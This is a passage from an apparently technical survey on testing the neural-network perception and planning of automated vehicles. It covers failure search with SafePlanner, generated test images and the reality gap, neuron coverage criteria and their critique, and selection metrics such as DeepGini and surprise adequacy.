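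Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculate the share of attempts that failed in each cell. They treat a combination as highly likely to cause failure if this share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight attempts to qualify, even if all of them fail. A team can use the share to decide which conditions to investigate first, but not as a failure rate for the road, because many of the attempts are small changes to drives that had already gone badly.

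The axes have to be properties a program can measure. In the digit experiments, people suggested "smoothness" as a feature, but the best formula for it correlated only 0.05 with their ratings, so Zohdinasab and colleagues left it out.

Sometimes a team already knows which conditions it needs to test. For example, if recordings from a new city show many half-hidden signs in low sun, and the development data has few, the team wants failures that combine those features. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes DeepAtash, a tool that searches for failures with chosen features. Because full simulations are slow, a version for driving uses a fast approximate model to predict which scenes are worth simulating.

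### Searching for dangerous traffic

Vehicles must handle traffic as well as different road shapes and weather. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched for traffic situations that make Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, behave dangerously in a simulator. It tested the planner, the software that uses information about the vehicle's surroundings to determine where the vehicle should go.

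They first read Apollo's code to find the situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign, and the possible changes between them. They could test 30 of the 80 changes. They combined these with 32 ways another vehicle might get in the way, such as cutting in from the left and braking, which gave 712 starting scenarios. The tool then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and movements. It chose which scenarios to favour based on the distance between the vehicles, the distance of Apollo's car from the centre of its lane, and the car's angle to the lane. A test failed if Apollo's car hit something, stood still for too long or did not complete its task.

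Kim and colleagues found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes. They fixed four of the causes and saw no side effects.

One cause, responsible for 48 of the 520, involved a stop sign. Apollo stops the car by placing a virtual wall in front of it and removes the wall only in stop-sign mode. In these tests, the car failed to change lanes and calculated a new route after its front had crossed the stop line. The software then switched to ordinary lane-following, which cannot remove the wall, so the car stayed stuck. The fault was in conventional planning code, so a perfect stop-sign detector would not have prevented it.

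Kim and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ones, running each for nine hours. Random testing found four kinds of fault, while SafePlanner found ten. Removing either the planned starting scenarios or the guided search from SafePlanner reduced its total by 30%. Random testing found its last new fault within three hours, although SafePlanner's results show that others remained. A long period without new failures may therefore mean only that the search method can't find the remaining ones. SafePlanner is also limited, since its scenarios contain only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, and no pedestrians.

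### Making images that nobody can collect

Many boundary cases are too rare or dangerous to record, such as a badly damaged sign in heavy fog at dusk or a child stepping into the road. For such cases, Paterson and colleagues alter existing images.

Besides haze, DeepCert can imitate blur and high contrast. For blur, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, as if the lens were out of focus or wet. For contrast, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it uses

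x′ = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε)

and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. At ε = 0.4, every value below 0.2 becomes black and every value above 0.8 becomes white, so a sign in deep shade can disappear completely. These changes are cheap, and the labelled box stays where it was. But they leave out much of what happens in real weather. Someone who adds fog to a dry, sunny photograph gets a foggy scene with sharp shadows.

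A simulator can change everything in the scene and supplies the labels. It can also run a closed loop, in which braking changes what the camera records next. But its images may differ from those of a real camera in ways that affect the network's output.

Mixed reality adds simulated objects to real driving. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) inserted virtual obstacles into the live camera images of a small real car. A team testing stop-sign recognition could drive on a closed track and add a virtual bus that hides the sign until the last moment. The road, the light and the brakes would be real, and nobody would be in danger.

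Newer methods use generative models. A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a description or sketch of the scene. A world model predicts how a scene will continue, so it can produce video that responds to the vehicle's actions. Zohdinasab used diffusion models in DeepTheia, a test generator that chooses the axes of a feature map and alters images automatically, so experts don't have to model the input first. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator, mentions the model Cosmos-Transfer as a way to make simulated scenes look more like real video.

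A generated scene can look realistic and still be wrong. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that an image remains synthetic even if the model that made it learned from real recordings. A generator is also likely to be least reliable for things that were rare in its training data, such as damaged stop signs in fog, which are what the team wants it to draw. It might draw the sign undamaged, misspell its text or move it outside the labelled box.

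### Whether generated images are fair tests

A generated image is a fair test only if a person can still recognise what it shows and the label is still right. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge whether images from five generators were valid. All the images had caused a misprediction. Two people checked each image, and the results include only the images on which they agreed.

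Multiplying the share of images that people found valid by the share of those that kept their label gives the proportion of fair tests:

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Settings of a generative model | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | Settings of a generative model | 53% | 37% | 100% |
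| DeepJanus | Curves | 93% | 5% | – |

Sinvad's house-number results show why both checks matter. People recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. If the generator turns a 5 into a convincing 1 and the network classifies it as a 1, the test counts a correct answer as an error. A team that counted all these mispredictions would overstate the number of real ones more than tenfold. The photograph results are less reliable, because they cover only 20 images per generator and people agreed on only half of Sinvad's.

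DLFuzz did well on digits and photographs because it makes very small changes. But a valid image can still be very unlikely. Riccio and Tonella note that such small changes seldom occur in real use unless the camera malfunctions, so they are more relevant to attacks.

Automatic filters can reduce the work of checking, and their results matched people's judgments on 78% of the images, but they made serious mistakes. The filters learned what normal images look like from the network's training data. They rejected all the DeepJanus house numbers that people had accepted, apparently because these were black and white, and accepted Sinvad photographs that people found meaningless. A team that relies on such a filter may discard the unfamiliar images it most needs.

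People should therefore check at least a sample of the images from every generator and condition, including those the detector gets right. They should draw their own boxes around the sign, without seeing the original label or the detector's answer. If many of their boxes differ from the original ones, the team cannot use that group of images to measure performance.

### How well simulated failures match real ones

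Even a scene with perfect labels can give the wrong result in a simulator. The vehicle may pass because the simulated camera is too clear or the brakes are too good, which creates false confidence. It may also fail because of a flaw in the simulation, which wastes developers' time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce differences between simulation and reality in tests of automated driving. Only 61 measured more than one of four things: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. Even those measurements do not show which differences change a test's result. Making simulated images look more like real ones is therefore weak evidence that the test results are correct.

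Lambertenghi and colleagues compared verdicts more directly in a 2025 experiment. They ran hundreds of tests with a small car on indoor tracks, repeating the same layouts and obstacles in four setups: full simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, mixed reality, and a real car with real sensors. Full simulation underestimated how much real drives vary. Using a real car with simulated sensor data made the movement more realistic, but the images were still artificial. Of the three substitutes for fully real tests, mixed reality came closest to the real results and was the only one to reproduce the real system failures. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in steering and acceleration did.

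For a stop-sign detector, this suggests spending money on realistic camera images before realistic tyres. But the evidence comes from a toy-sized car at low speed, and these priorities could well change for a car braking from 80 km/h on a wet road.

A team can measure the gap between simulation and reality for its own vehicle by repeating some simulated tests on a track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test site, and concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying which tests are worth running on the track.

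Simulated passes are worth repeating on a track, as well as simulated failures. Suppose a team runs 1,000 simulated tests, of which 50 fail. It repeats 20 of the failures on a track, and 12 fail again. It also repeats 20 of the passes, and one fails. This suggests that about 30 of the 50 simulated failures are real, but also that about 48 of the 950 passes would fail on the track. One failure in 20 is too few for a precise estimate, but it shows that the team should not trust the passes yet.

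The limits of simulation matter less when the aim is to compare two conditions. *Fail2Drive* pairs each unusual route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so the two differ only in the planned change. If the vehicle passes the familiar version and fails the other, the change probably caused the failure, at least in the simulator. The paper does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

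*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 34506:2026 sets out how to judge whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy enough for safety evidence. The assessment covers how well the simulation performs, how it was developed and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because a simulator that reproduces braking well may still be useless for testing a camera in fog.

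This standard sets out the first internationally agreed method for such an assessment. Manufacturers can use it to support an application for approval under new United Nations rules, but they must still meet the requirements of those rules. The standard may also need updating to cover generative models. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

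### Whether the failures would ever happen

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) objects to all these searches because the scenarios they find may never happen in the real world. A program that can adjust every detail of a scene will find strange combinations, and developers who spend months on them may neglect ordinary failures.

The objection is largely right for calculated pixel noise, which matters mainly for deliberate attacks. It is also right about failure rates. SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, or 2.5%, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often Apollo would fail on the road. Estimating crash rates by simulation requires different methods, which a later section covers.

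But a strange scene can reveal a fault that could also affect ordinary driving. In another of SafePlanner's failures, the car could not reach its turning lane because the software allowed at most 3.8 metres between the centres of neighbouring lanes, and these were 3.88 metres apart. The search needed a particular route to expose the problem, but the same limit could stop the car wherever the map places lane centres more than 3.8 metres apart. Developers therefore need to find a failure's cause before they can judge how much it matters.

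Events that are rare for one driver also become common in a large fleet. If 1,000 vehicles each drive 50,000 kilometres a year, a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres will occur about 50 times a year. If a developer has driven a few hundred thousand kilometres without seeing a situation, that is weak evidence that the fleet won't encounter it.

A team can test the objection separately for each failure. It can first check that the scene is physically possible and inside the ODD, then repeat the test 100 times with small random changes to the light, positions and speeds. If the vehicle fails in 60 of the repeats, the problem covers a range of similar situations and someone will probably meet one of them. If it fails only in the original, the exact scene may be too unlikely to matter, although a series of such isolated failures would suggest a wider weakness. Searching recordings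 for similar scenes gives a rough idea of how often they occur.

This also fits the approach of ISO 21448. Riccio and Tonella explain that an earlier version of the standard expected developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. A team that dismisses a failure found by search should therefore record why and revisit the decision whenever the ODD changes, since a steep, narrow road that is implausible on a shuttle bus route in Hamburg may be ordinary in Lisbon.

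## Coverage of the network's internal activity

The searches in the previous section use only a network's inputs and outputs. Since 2017, researchers have also tried to measure how much of the network's interior a test set exercises, just as statement coverage measures the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Such a measure would suit the stop-sign team because it doesn't need labels or a list of conditions, so it might reveal gaps that nobody thought of.

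A network consists of small calculating units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, it passes on the total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise.

### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed the first such measure in *DeepXplore*, which describes a tool that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. They count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t*. The neuron coverage of a test set *T* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

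NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here *N* is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*.

A tiny invented network shows how to calculate this, and how little it can mean. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1: the redness *R* of an object and its resemblance *S* to an octagon. It has three hidden neurons and one output neuron:

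h₁ = max(0, R − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, S − 0.2)

h₃ = max(0, 1 − R − S)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 0.5

The network reports a stop sign if *y* is positive. With a threshold of zero, three objects give these results:

| Object | R | S | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | Stop sign (right) |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | No sign (right) |
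| Round red advertising board | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Stop sign (wrong) |

The stop sign activates three of the four neurons, and the grey wall activates the fourth. Two tests therefore reach 100% neuron coverage, and the network passes both. It gets the advertising board wrong, but a team that aims for full coverage has no reason to try the board.

Large networks also reach full coverage easily under some settings. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training inputs can be enough. Pei and colleagues' tool reached 100% coverage starting from 6 to 35 inputs, depending on the data set. But for the image networks, they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

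### Finer measures

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, look at the size of each neuron's output as well as whether it is active. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They then divide that range into *k* equal sections and count how many sections the tests reach. This is *k*-multisection neuron coverage:

KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

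Neuron boundary coverage deals with outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has one region above its range and one below it, so the measure is

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × |N|)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper regions. This avoids a problem with neurons that never output less than zero. If such a neuron's lowest training output was zero, no test can produce a lower one, so full boundary coverage is impossible.

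In the tiny network, suppose the hidden neurons' training ranges are 0–0.8, 0–0.8 and 0–1, and *k* is 4. Together, the stop sign and the wall reach two of the four sections of each neuron's range, so the *k*-multisection coverage of the hidden layer is 50%, which correctly suggests that two tests are too few. Adding the advertising board does not raise the coverage, because its values of 0.8, 0 and 0 all fall in sections that the other two objects have reached. Six objects with *R* = *S* = 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 would cover all 12 sections without including the board. The network's mistake comes from an unusual combination of ordinary values, which a measure that treats each neuron separately cannot detect.

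Sun and colleagues look at pairs of neurons instead, in a criterion modelled on MC/DC. Take a neuron *a* in one layer and a neuron *b* in the next. The tests cover this pair if they include two inputs for which *a* switches between active and inactive, every other neuron in *a*'s layer keeps its state, and *b* switches too. The coverage is

SS(T) = (pairs covered by some two inputs in T) / (all pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers)

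SS stands for "sign-sign", because both neurons' totals change sign. Three related criteria replace the sign change with a large change in value in the first neuron, the second or both. Any test set that achieves full sign-sign coverage also achieves full neuron coverage, but the work grows quickly with layer size, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs between them.

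The analogy with MC/DC fails because a neuron can stay active while its output changes a great deal. A condition in a program is only true or false, so it cannot vary while it is held fixed. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the total at *b* is 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃. The first input gives a₁ = 0.4 and zero for the others, so the total is 0.8. The second gives a₂ = 2 and zero for the others, so the total is −14. Under the criterion, a₂ counts as unchanged because a total of exactly zero counts as active, and the switch at *b* is attributed to a₁. The change in a₂ actually caused it, since changing only a₁ would have made the total zero and left *b* active.

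### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

If no test runs a line of code, no test can reveal a mistake in it. Low statement coverage is therefore a warning, even though high coverage proves little. In a neural network, however, every input runs the same calculations, including those for inactive neurons, whose zeros help to determine the answer. The tiny network misreads the advertising board even though h₂ correctly stays at zero.

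If tests miss a line of code, engineers can also read it, trace it to a requirement, and then write a test for it or delete it. Engineers do not write individual neurons to satisfy requirements, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature of the input. If a neuron in the stop-sign detector never activates during testing, it may respond to something rare and important, such as a sign half covered in snow, or only to inputs that no camera could record. The team cannot tell which from the coverage figure.

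The coverage figure also depends on settings that have no counterpart in statement coverage. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran sets of 5,000 texts through Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Average neuron coverage was 97% with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75. The choice of *k* also matters. On one of Ma and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, the same 10,000 images reached 70% of the sections when *k* was 1,000 and 40% when it was 10,000. A report of "90% coverage" can't be interpreted without these settings, and there is no theory for determining which settings are right.

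### The original evidence

Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage mainly by comparing it with code coverage. Ten random inputs ran every line of the Python code for each of their 15 networks, but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. The comparison is a weak argument for neuron coverage, because almost any other measure would also look better than code coverage.

Another of their experiments shows that neuron coverage responds to real differences between inputs. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. A test set with more kinds of input will therefore tend to have higher coverage. This is useful for unlabelled images, since a team with labelled ones could just count how many different digits the set contains.

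Pei and colleagues also ran their search on 2,000 digit images with and without a reward for activating new neurons. In three runs, the reward raised coverage by just over one percentage point, increased the average change to each image by 7% to 30%, and reduced the number of disagreements found between the networks by 10% to 14%. They argue that fewer but more diverse failures are preferable, which is reasonable. However, they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and the one it came from. A larger distance shows that the search changed the images more, but it does not show that the failures were more varied or had different causes.

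Ma and colleagues tested whether coverage rises when a test set contains more errors. They added adversarial images, with calculated pixel noise like that in the panda picture, to ordinary test images. For one digit classifier, *k*-multisection coverage with 10,000 sections rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. For ResNet-50, a much larger network for photographs, boundary coverage rose from 4.1% to 11.5%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

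But each test set had also doubled in size, and more inputs reach more sections whether or not they cause errors. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly and at random over its range, 10,000 inputs would reach about 63% of 10,000 sections, and 20,000 inputs would reach about 86%. The experiment needed a comparison with the same number of extra, correctly classified images.

Sun and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness. They generated tests for ten digit classifiers, covering 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs under the sign-sign criterion. Between 6% and 19% of the generated input pairs were adversarial, meaning that the classifier gave different answers for two very similar images. But their program also kept the two images as similar as possible, which is itself a good way to find adversarial pairs, so the results do not show how much the coverage criterion contributed.

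### The criticism of 2019 to 2022

Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space these criteria define. In their view, earlier tools probably found so many errors because they were searching for errors, and the high coverage was a side effect.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of deliberately raising coverage. They added a reward for neuron coverage to existing methods of generating adversarial images. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular outputs. For a team that needs realistic tests, the loss of naturalness is at least as serious as the drop in detected defects.

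Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided searches with searches that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. The gradient searches found more defects, and retraining on their results made networks more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with a larger network and higher-resolution images and reached the same conclusion. However, retraining on errors from the gradient searches did not repair the errors that the coverage-guided search had found, so the two methods seem to find different weaknesses.

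Developers of later testing tools largely accepted the criticism. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage cannot indicate how effective a testing approach is. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that ranking tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient. *DeepGini* (2019) had already explained why *k*-multisection coverage is poor at ranking tests. A single input normally falls into exactly one section of each neuron's range, so almost every image gets the same score.

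The critics' experiments are also limited because, like the original studies, they mostly judged success by adversarial examples, which drivers are unlikely to meet by chance. A measure that is poor at finding adversarial examples could still help a team notice that its test set has no images of snow.

### Newer criteria and a fairer test

Supporters responded by changing the criteria. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some criteria that sort a layer's outputs into clusters and count how many clusters the tests reach, and others that follow paths of neurons through several layers. Both are meant to capture the combinations of neuron activity that single-neuron measures miss.

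Ren and colleagues tested two criteria from 2023 alongside the older ones. The first, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together:

NLC(T) = Σ over layers Σᵢⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Here cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs across the test set. The second, causality-aware coverage, measures how many causal links between neurons a statistical test can recover from the test results.

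The experiments used transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many recent image models. The largest had 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. Separately, they added 5,000 altered copies that it still got right. Ma and colleagues' experiment did not include this comparison.

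Adding the wrong answers raised coverage by nearly the same amount as adding the right ones. In models built like Llama-2, for example, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the wrong answers and 21.6 with the right ones. Across all the criteria and types of model, the average difference was about 0.3 percentage points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are far too small to help a team judge whether a test set is good at finding errors.

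The criteria were much better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few of them. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. It also scored sets covering two categories higher than sets covering one, and produced the full expected order in 30 of 33 cases. Boundary coverage and causality-aware coverage ranked the sets correctly every time. Neuron coverage sometimes failed because it was already at or near 100%.

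NLC often fell when Ren and colleagues added tests, which is strange for a measure of completeness. It can fall because its formula uses variance. If a neuron outputs 0 and 10 on two tests, the variance is 25. A third test with an output of 5 exercises the neuron more but reduces the variance to about 17. A modified version of NLC ignores inputs that lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

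Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new texts. They started from 1,000 texts, made random changes such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept altering the texts that increased coverage. Each method generated 10,000 texts:

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
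| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone revealed 15 more errors, which could easily be chance. The three measures together revealed 456 more, an increase of 29%. This gain is useful, but each method got the same number of texts instead of the same amount of time. Calculating coverage takes extra time that could have been used to produce more tests with random changes. It is also unknown whether the gain would carry over to a stop-sign detector, because these models processed text.

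### What a test team can do with these measures

The stop-sign team can use internal coverage to compare unlabelled test sets, provided the sets are the same size and the threshold is high enough that neither gets close to 100% coverage. Suppose it has 5,000 frames from one street and 5,000 from twenty towns. If the second set doesn't achieve higher coverage, its frames may be less varied than they look, and the team should inspect them before paying for labels. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also classifies these measures as ways to assess diversity. The next section compares them with other ways to choose images for labelling.

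Boundary coverage can help find conditions missing from the list. If frames from a new route push many neurons outside their training range, the network is processing something unfamiliar, and a person can look for what the frames have in common. It may be a new kind of street lighting that belongs in the ODD, or a dirty lens. But the team should not try to push every neuron outside its range, because many of the images that do so may show nothing the vehicle will ever meet.

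Coverage can also guide a search for failures, preferably using several coverage measures together. The team should run an unguided search for the same length of time to check that the guidance helps.

A coverage percentage does not show that the detector is safe. Neuron coverage of 95% is unrelated to the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames, and it does not measure how often the detector fails. Coverage is also a bad target. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, adding slightly altered copies of texts that the models still classified correctly raised boundary coverage by about 20 percentage points. A team under pressure to reach a coverage target could do the same with its photographs and learn almost nothing new about the detector.

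SCSC accepts that neuron-based measures, especially measures of combinations, may offer helpful insights, but warns that they are not directly equivalent to statement coverage or MC/DC. It expects teams to consider input coverage as well. An assessor used to aviation software could easily misread "100% MC/DC-style coverage", so a team that reports such a figure should state the exact criterion, the settings and the layers it measured.

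The coverage figure also applies to only one version of the network. Retraining changes the weights, so a neuron that responded to red edges may respond to something else, and the team has to measure coverage again. Compressing the detector for the vehicle's computer can also change its neurons' outputs. SCSC notes that hardware built for neural networks may not give easy access to those outputs. If it doesn't, the team can measure coverage only on a development computer, where the neurons may not behave exactly as they do in the vehicle.

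## Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling every input is rarely possible. *DeepGini* gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to label. A test vehicle that records 30 frames per second for eight hours collects 864,000 frames, and a team may be able to pay for labels on only a few hundred. If the vehicle's stop-sign detector gets 1% of frames wrong, 300 frames chosen at random will contain about three errors, too few to show a pattern.

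However, running the network on unlabelled frames takes little effort. Researchers have therefore proposed formulas, called test selection metrics, that use the network's outputs or internal activity to select which frames people should label.

### Scoring uncertainty

Most classification networks end with a step called softmax, which turns the raw scores into one probability per class. The DeepGini score of an input *x* is

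G(x) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where *pᵢ* is the probability for class *i*. If someone drew two classes at random according to these probabilities, G would be the chance that they differed. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Entropy measures nearly the same thing:

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a classifier sorts small image sections into stop signs, other signs and no sign. The table uses invented numbers, and the text below explains the last column.

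| Image | Stop sign | Other sign | No sign | Answer | DeepGini | Entropy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at dusk | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.58 | 1.36 | 0.6 |
| Stop sign behind a branch | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Right | 0.54 | 1.30 | 0.5 |
| Red advertising board | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Wrong | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| Clear stop sign | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Right | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

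A team that can label only two of these images and chooses them by DeepGini or entropy will find the error at dusk but miss the one involving the advertising board.

The real detector draws boxes, and the team can score each one, but a stop sign that the detector misses completely has no box and so no score. *TopoMap* (2025) points out that scores based on softmax work only for classifiers, while Monte Carlo dropout also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. This method runs the same image several times, switching off different neurons at random each time, and measures how much the answers vary. The team could use it to find frames where a box appears in only some runs.

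### Surprise, diversity and clusters

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed comparing the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. Good test inputs should be surprising, but not excessively so, since an image of pure static would also be surprising. The distance-based version, DSA, is

DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

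Here distₐ is the distance from *x* to the nearest training input of the class the network chose, and dist_b is the distance from that training input to the nearest training input of any other class. Both are distances between lists of neuron outputs. For the advertising board in the table, a distₐ of 4 and a dist_b of 5 would give a surprise of 0.8, the highest of the four images.

Scoring images one at a time has a drawback with video, because the fifty highest scores may all belong to consecutive frames of one badly lit sign. Geometric diversity avoids this by scoring a whole selection *S*. A separately trained network describes each image by a row of numbers, and the rows form a matrix *V*:

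GD(S) = det(V·Vᵀ)

The determinant is large when the rows point in different directions. For two images whose rows have length 1, it equals 1 − c², where *c* is their cosine similarity. Two consecutive frames with a similarity of 0.99 score 0.02, while two different scenes with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared three measures of how varied a set of images is and found geometric diversity the best. This measure doesn't depend on the network under test, so a varied selection may contain only easy images. *DeepGD* (2023) therefore combines diversity with the network's uncertainty. It selected more varied sets than the other methods that don't use the network's internals, but this is to be expected because the comparison used the same diversity measure that DeepGD maximises.

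Clustering methods sort the images into groups and take some from each. One of them, MCP, groups images by their two most likely classes and picks those for which the two probabilities are closest. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that this works badly with many classes. Ten classes give 90 groups, but 100 classes give 9,900, which may be more than the number of images the team can label. They measured success by

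TRC = errors found / min(labelling budget, all errors in the data)

so a perfect selection scores 1. On two networks for traffic signs with 43 classes, MCP scored 0.24 and 0.17, against 0.63 and 0.64 for DeepGini.

### Comparing the methods

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 metrics, counting random choice as one, for three purposes: finding faults, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining. They used 13 networks that read handwritten digits, judged film reviews, detected malicious Android apps or predicted steering angles from road images. Some test sets resembled the training data. In others, half the inputs came from one of five kinds of shift:

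| Shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrupted | Images with blur, noise or weather effects |
| Adversarial | Inputs with changes calculated to cause errors |
| Temporal | Apps from later years than the training data |
| Natural | Road images from a different data set |
| Label | Many more malicious apps than usual |

This gave 30 settings. Ten of the metrics work in all 30 and five only in the 22 settings with classifiers, so with selections of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs the study covered 1,640 scenarios. The following averages are for those 22 settings, in which people would have labelled 125 inputs on average:

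| Method | Mispredictions found | Clusters of mispredictions | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| DSA | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |

About 84% of the inputs that DSA selected were mispredicted. The ranking of the methods hardly changed with the kind of shift, so a team may not need a different method for each new environment.

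The overall averages that Zhang and colleagues report are not comparable between methods. Random choice averages 21.6 mispredictions, but that includes eight settings with steering networks, to which DeepGini and DSA do not apply. In those eight, a misprediction is a steering error above a threshold, and the counts are averaged over thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. Neuron coverage found the most mispredictions in these settings, 66.1 against 38.3 for random choice. This is better than the earlier criticism of neuron coverage would suggest, but all eight settings used the same kind of driving task.

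DSA's lead over DeepGini is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues tested eight fault-finding methods on five image data sets and labelled 10% of each. DeepGini scored an average of 0.69, DSA 0.61 and random choice 0.14. An even simpler rule, picking the images whose top predicted probability is lowest, scored 0.70. On traffic signs, DSA was slightly ahead of DeepGini for one network and clearly behind for the other.

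A team can check which method finds the most errors in its own detector without paying for new labels. It can hide the labels of its internal test data, let each method select 200 images, and count the detector's errors on them. The methods' speed is unlikely to matter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DSA took about ten minutes on average and DeepGini took less than one, while people need much longer to label 200 images.

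### From mispredictions to faults

Two hundred mispredictions may all have the same cause, so Zhang and colleagues also counted clusters of similar mispredictions, treating each cluster as one fault. For images, they used ResNet-50 to turn each mispredicted image into a list of numbers, UMAP to shorten the lists, and DBSCAN to group images whose shortened lists were close together.

To check this, they retrained networks on 85% of the inputs in one cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by an average of 67 to 87 percentage points, depending on the data set, while accuracy on the other clusters rose by only 16 to 32. They conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault. This is a little too strong, because they checked only three clusters per data set, and the gains in other clusters suggest that some causes overlap. Still, the clusters are useful to developers who need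 to know what to repair.

A method can find many mispredictions but few faults. In one experiment with film reviews, Zhang and colleagues selected between 500 and 1,000 reviews at a time. DSA found an average of 610 mispredictions, but they formed fewer than three clusters. DAT, which combines uncertain inputs of a familiar kind with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones, found only 193 mispredictions, in about 17 clusters. DAT's selection would have been much more useful to a team looking for different weaknesses.

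The stop-sign team can reduce such repetition by labelling in rounds. After labelling the first 50 frames, it can group the errors and look at each group. If 30 of the frames show signs against a low sun, the next round should leave out most frames that resemble those 30. The team should also include only one frame of each sign per journey.

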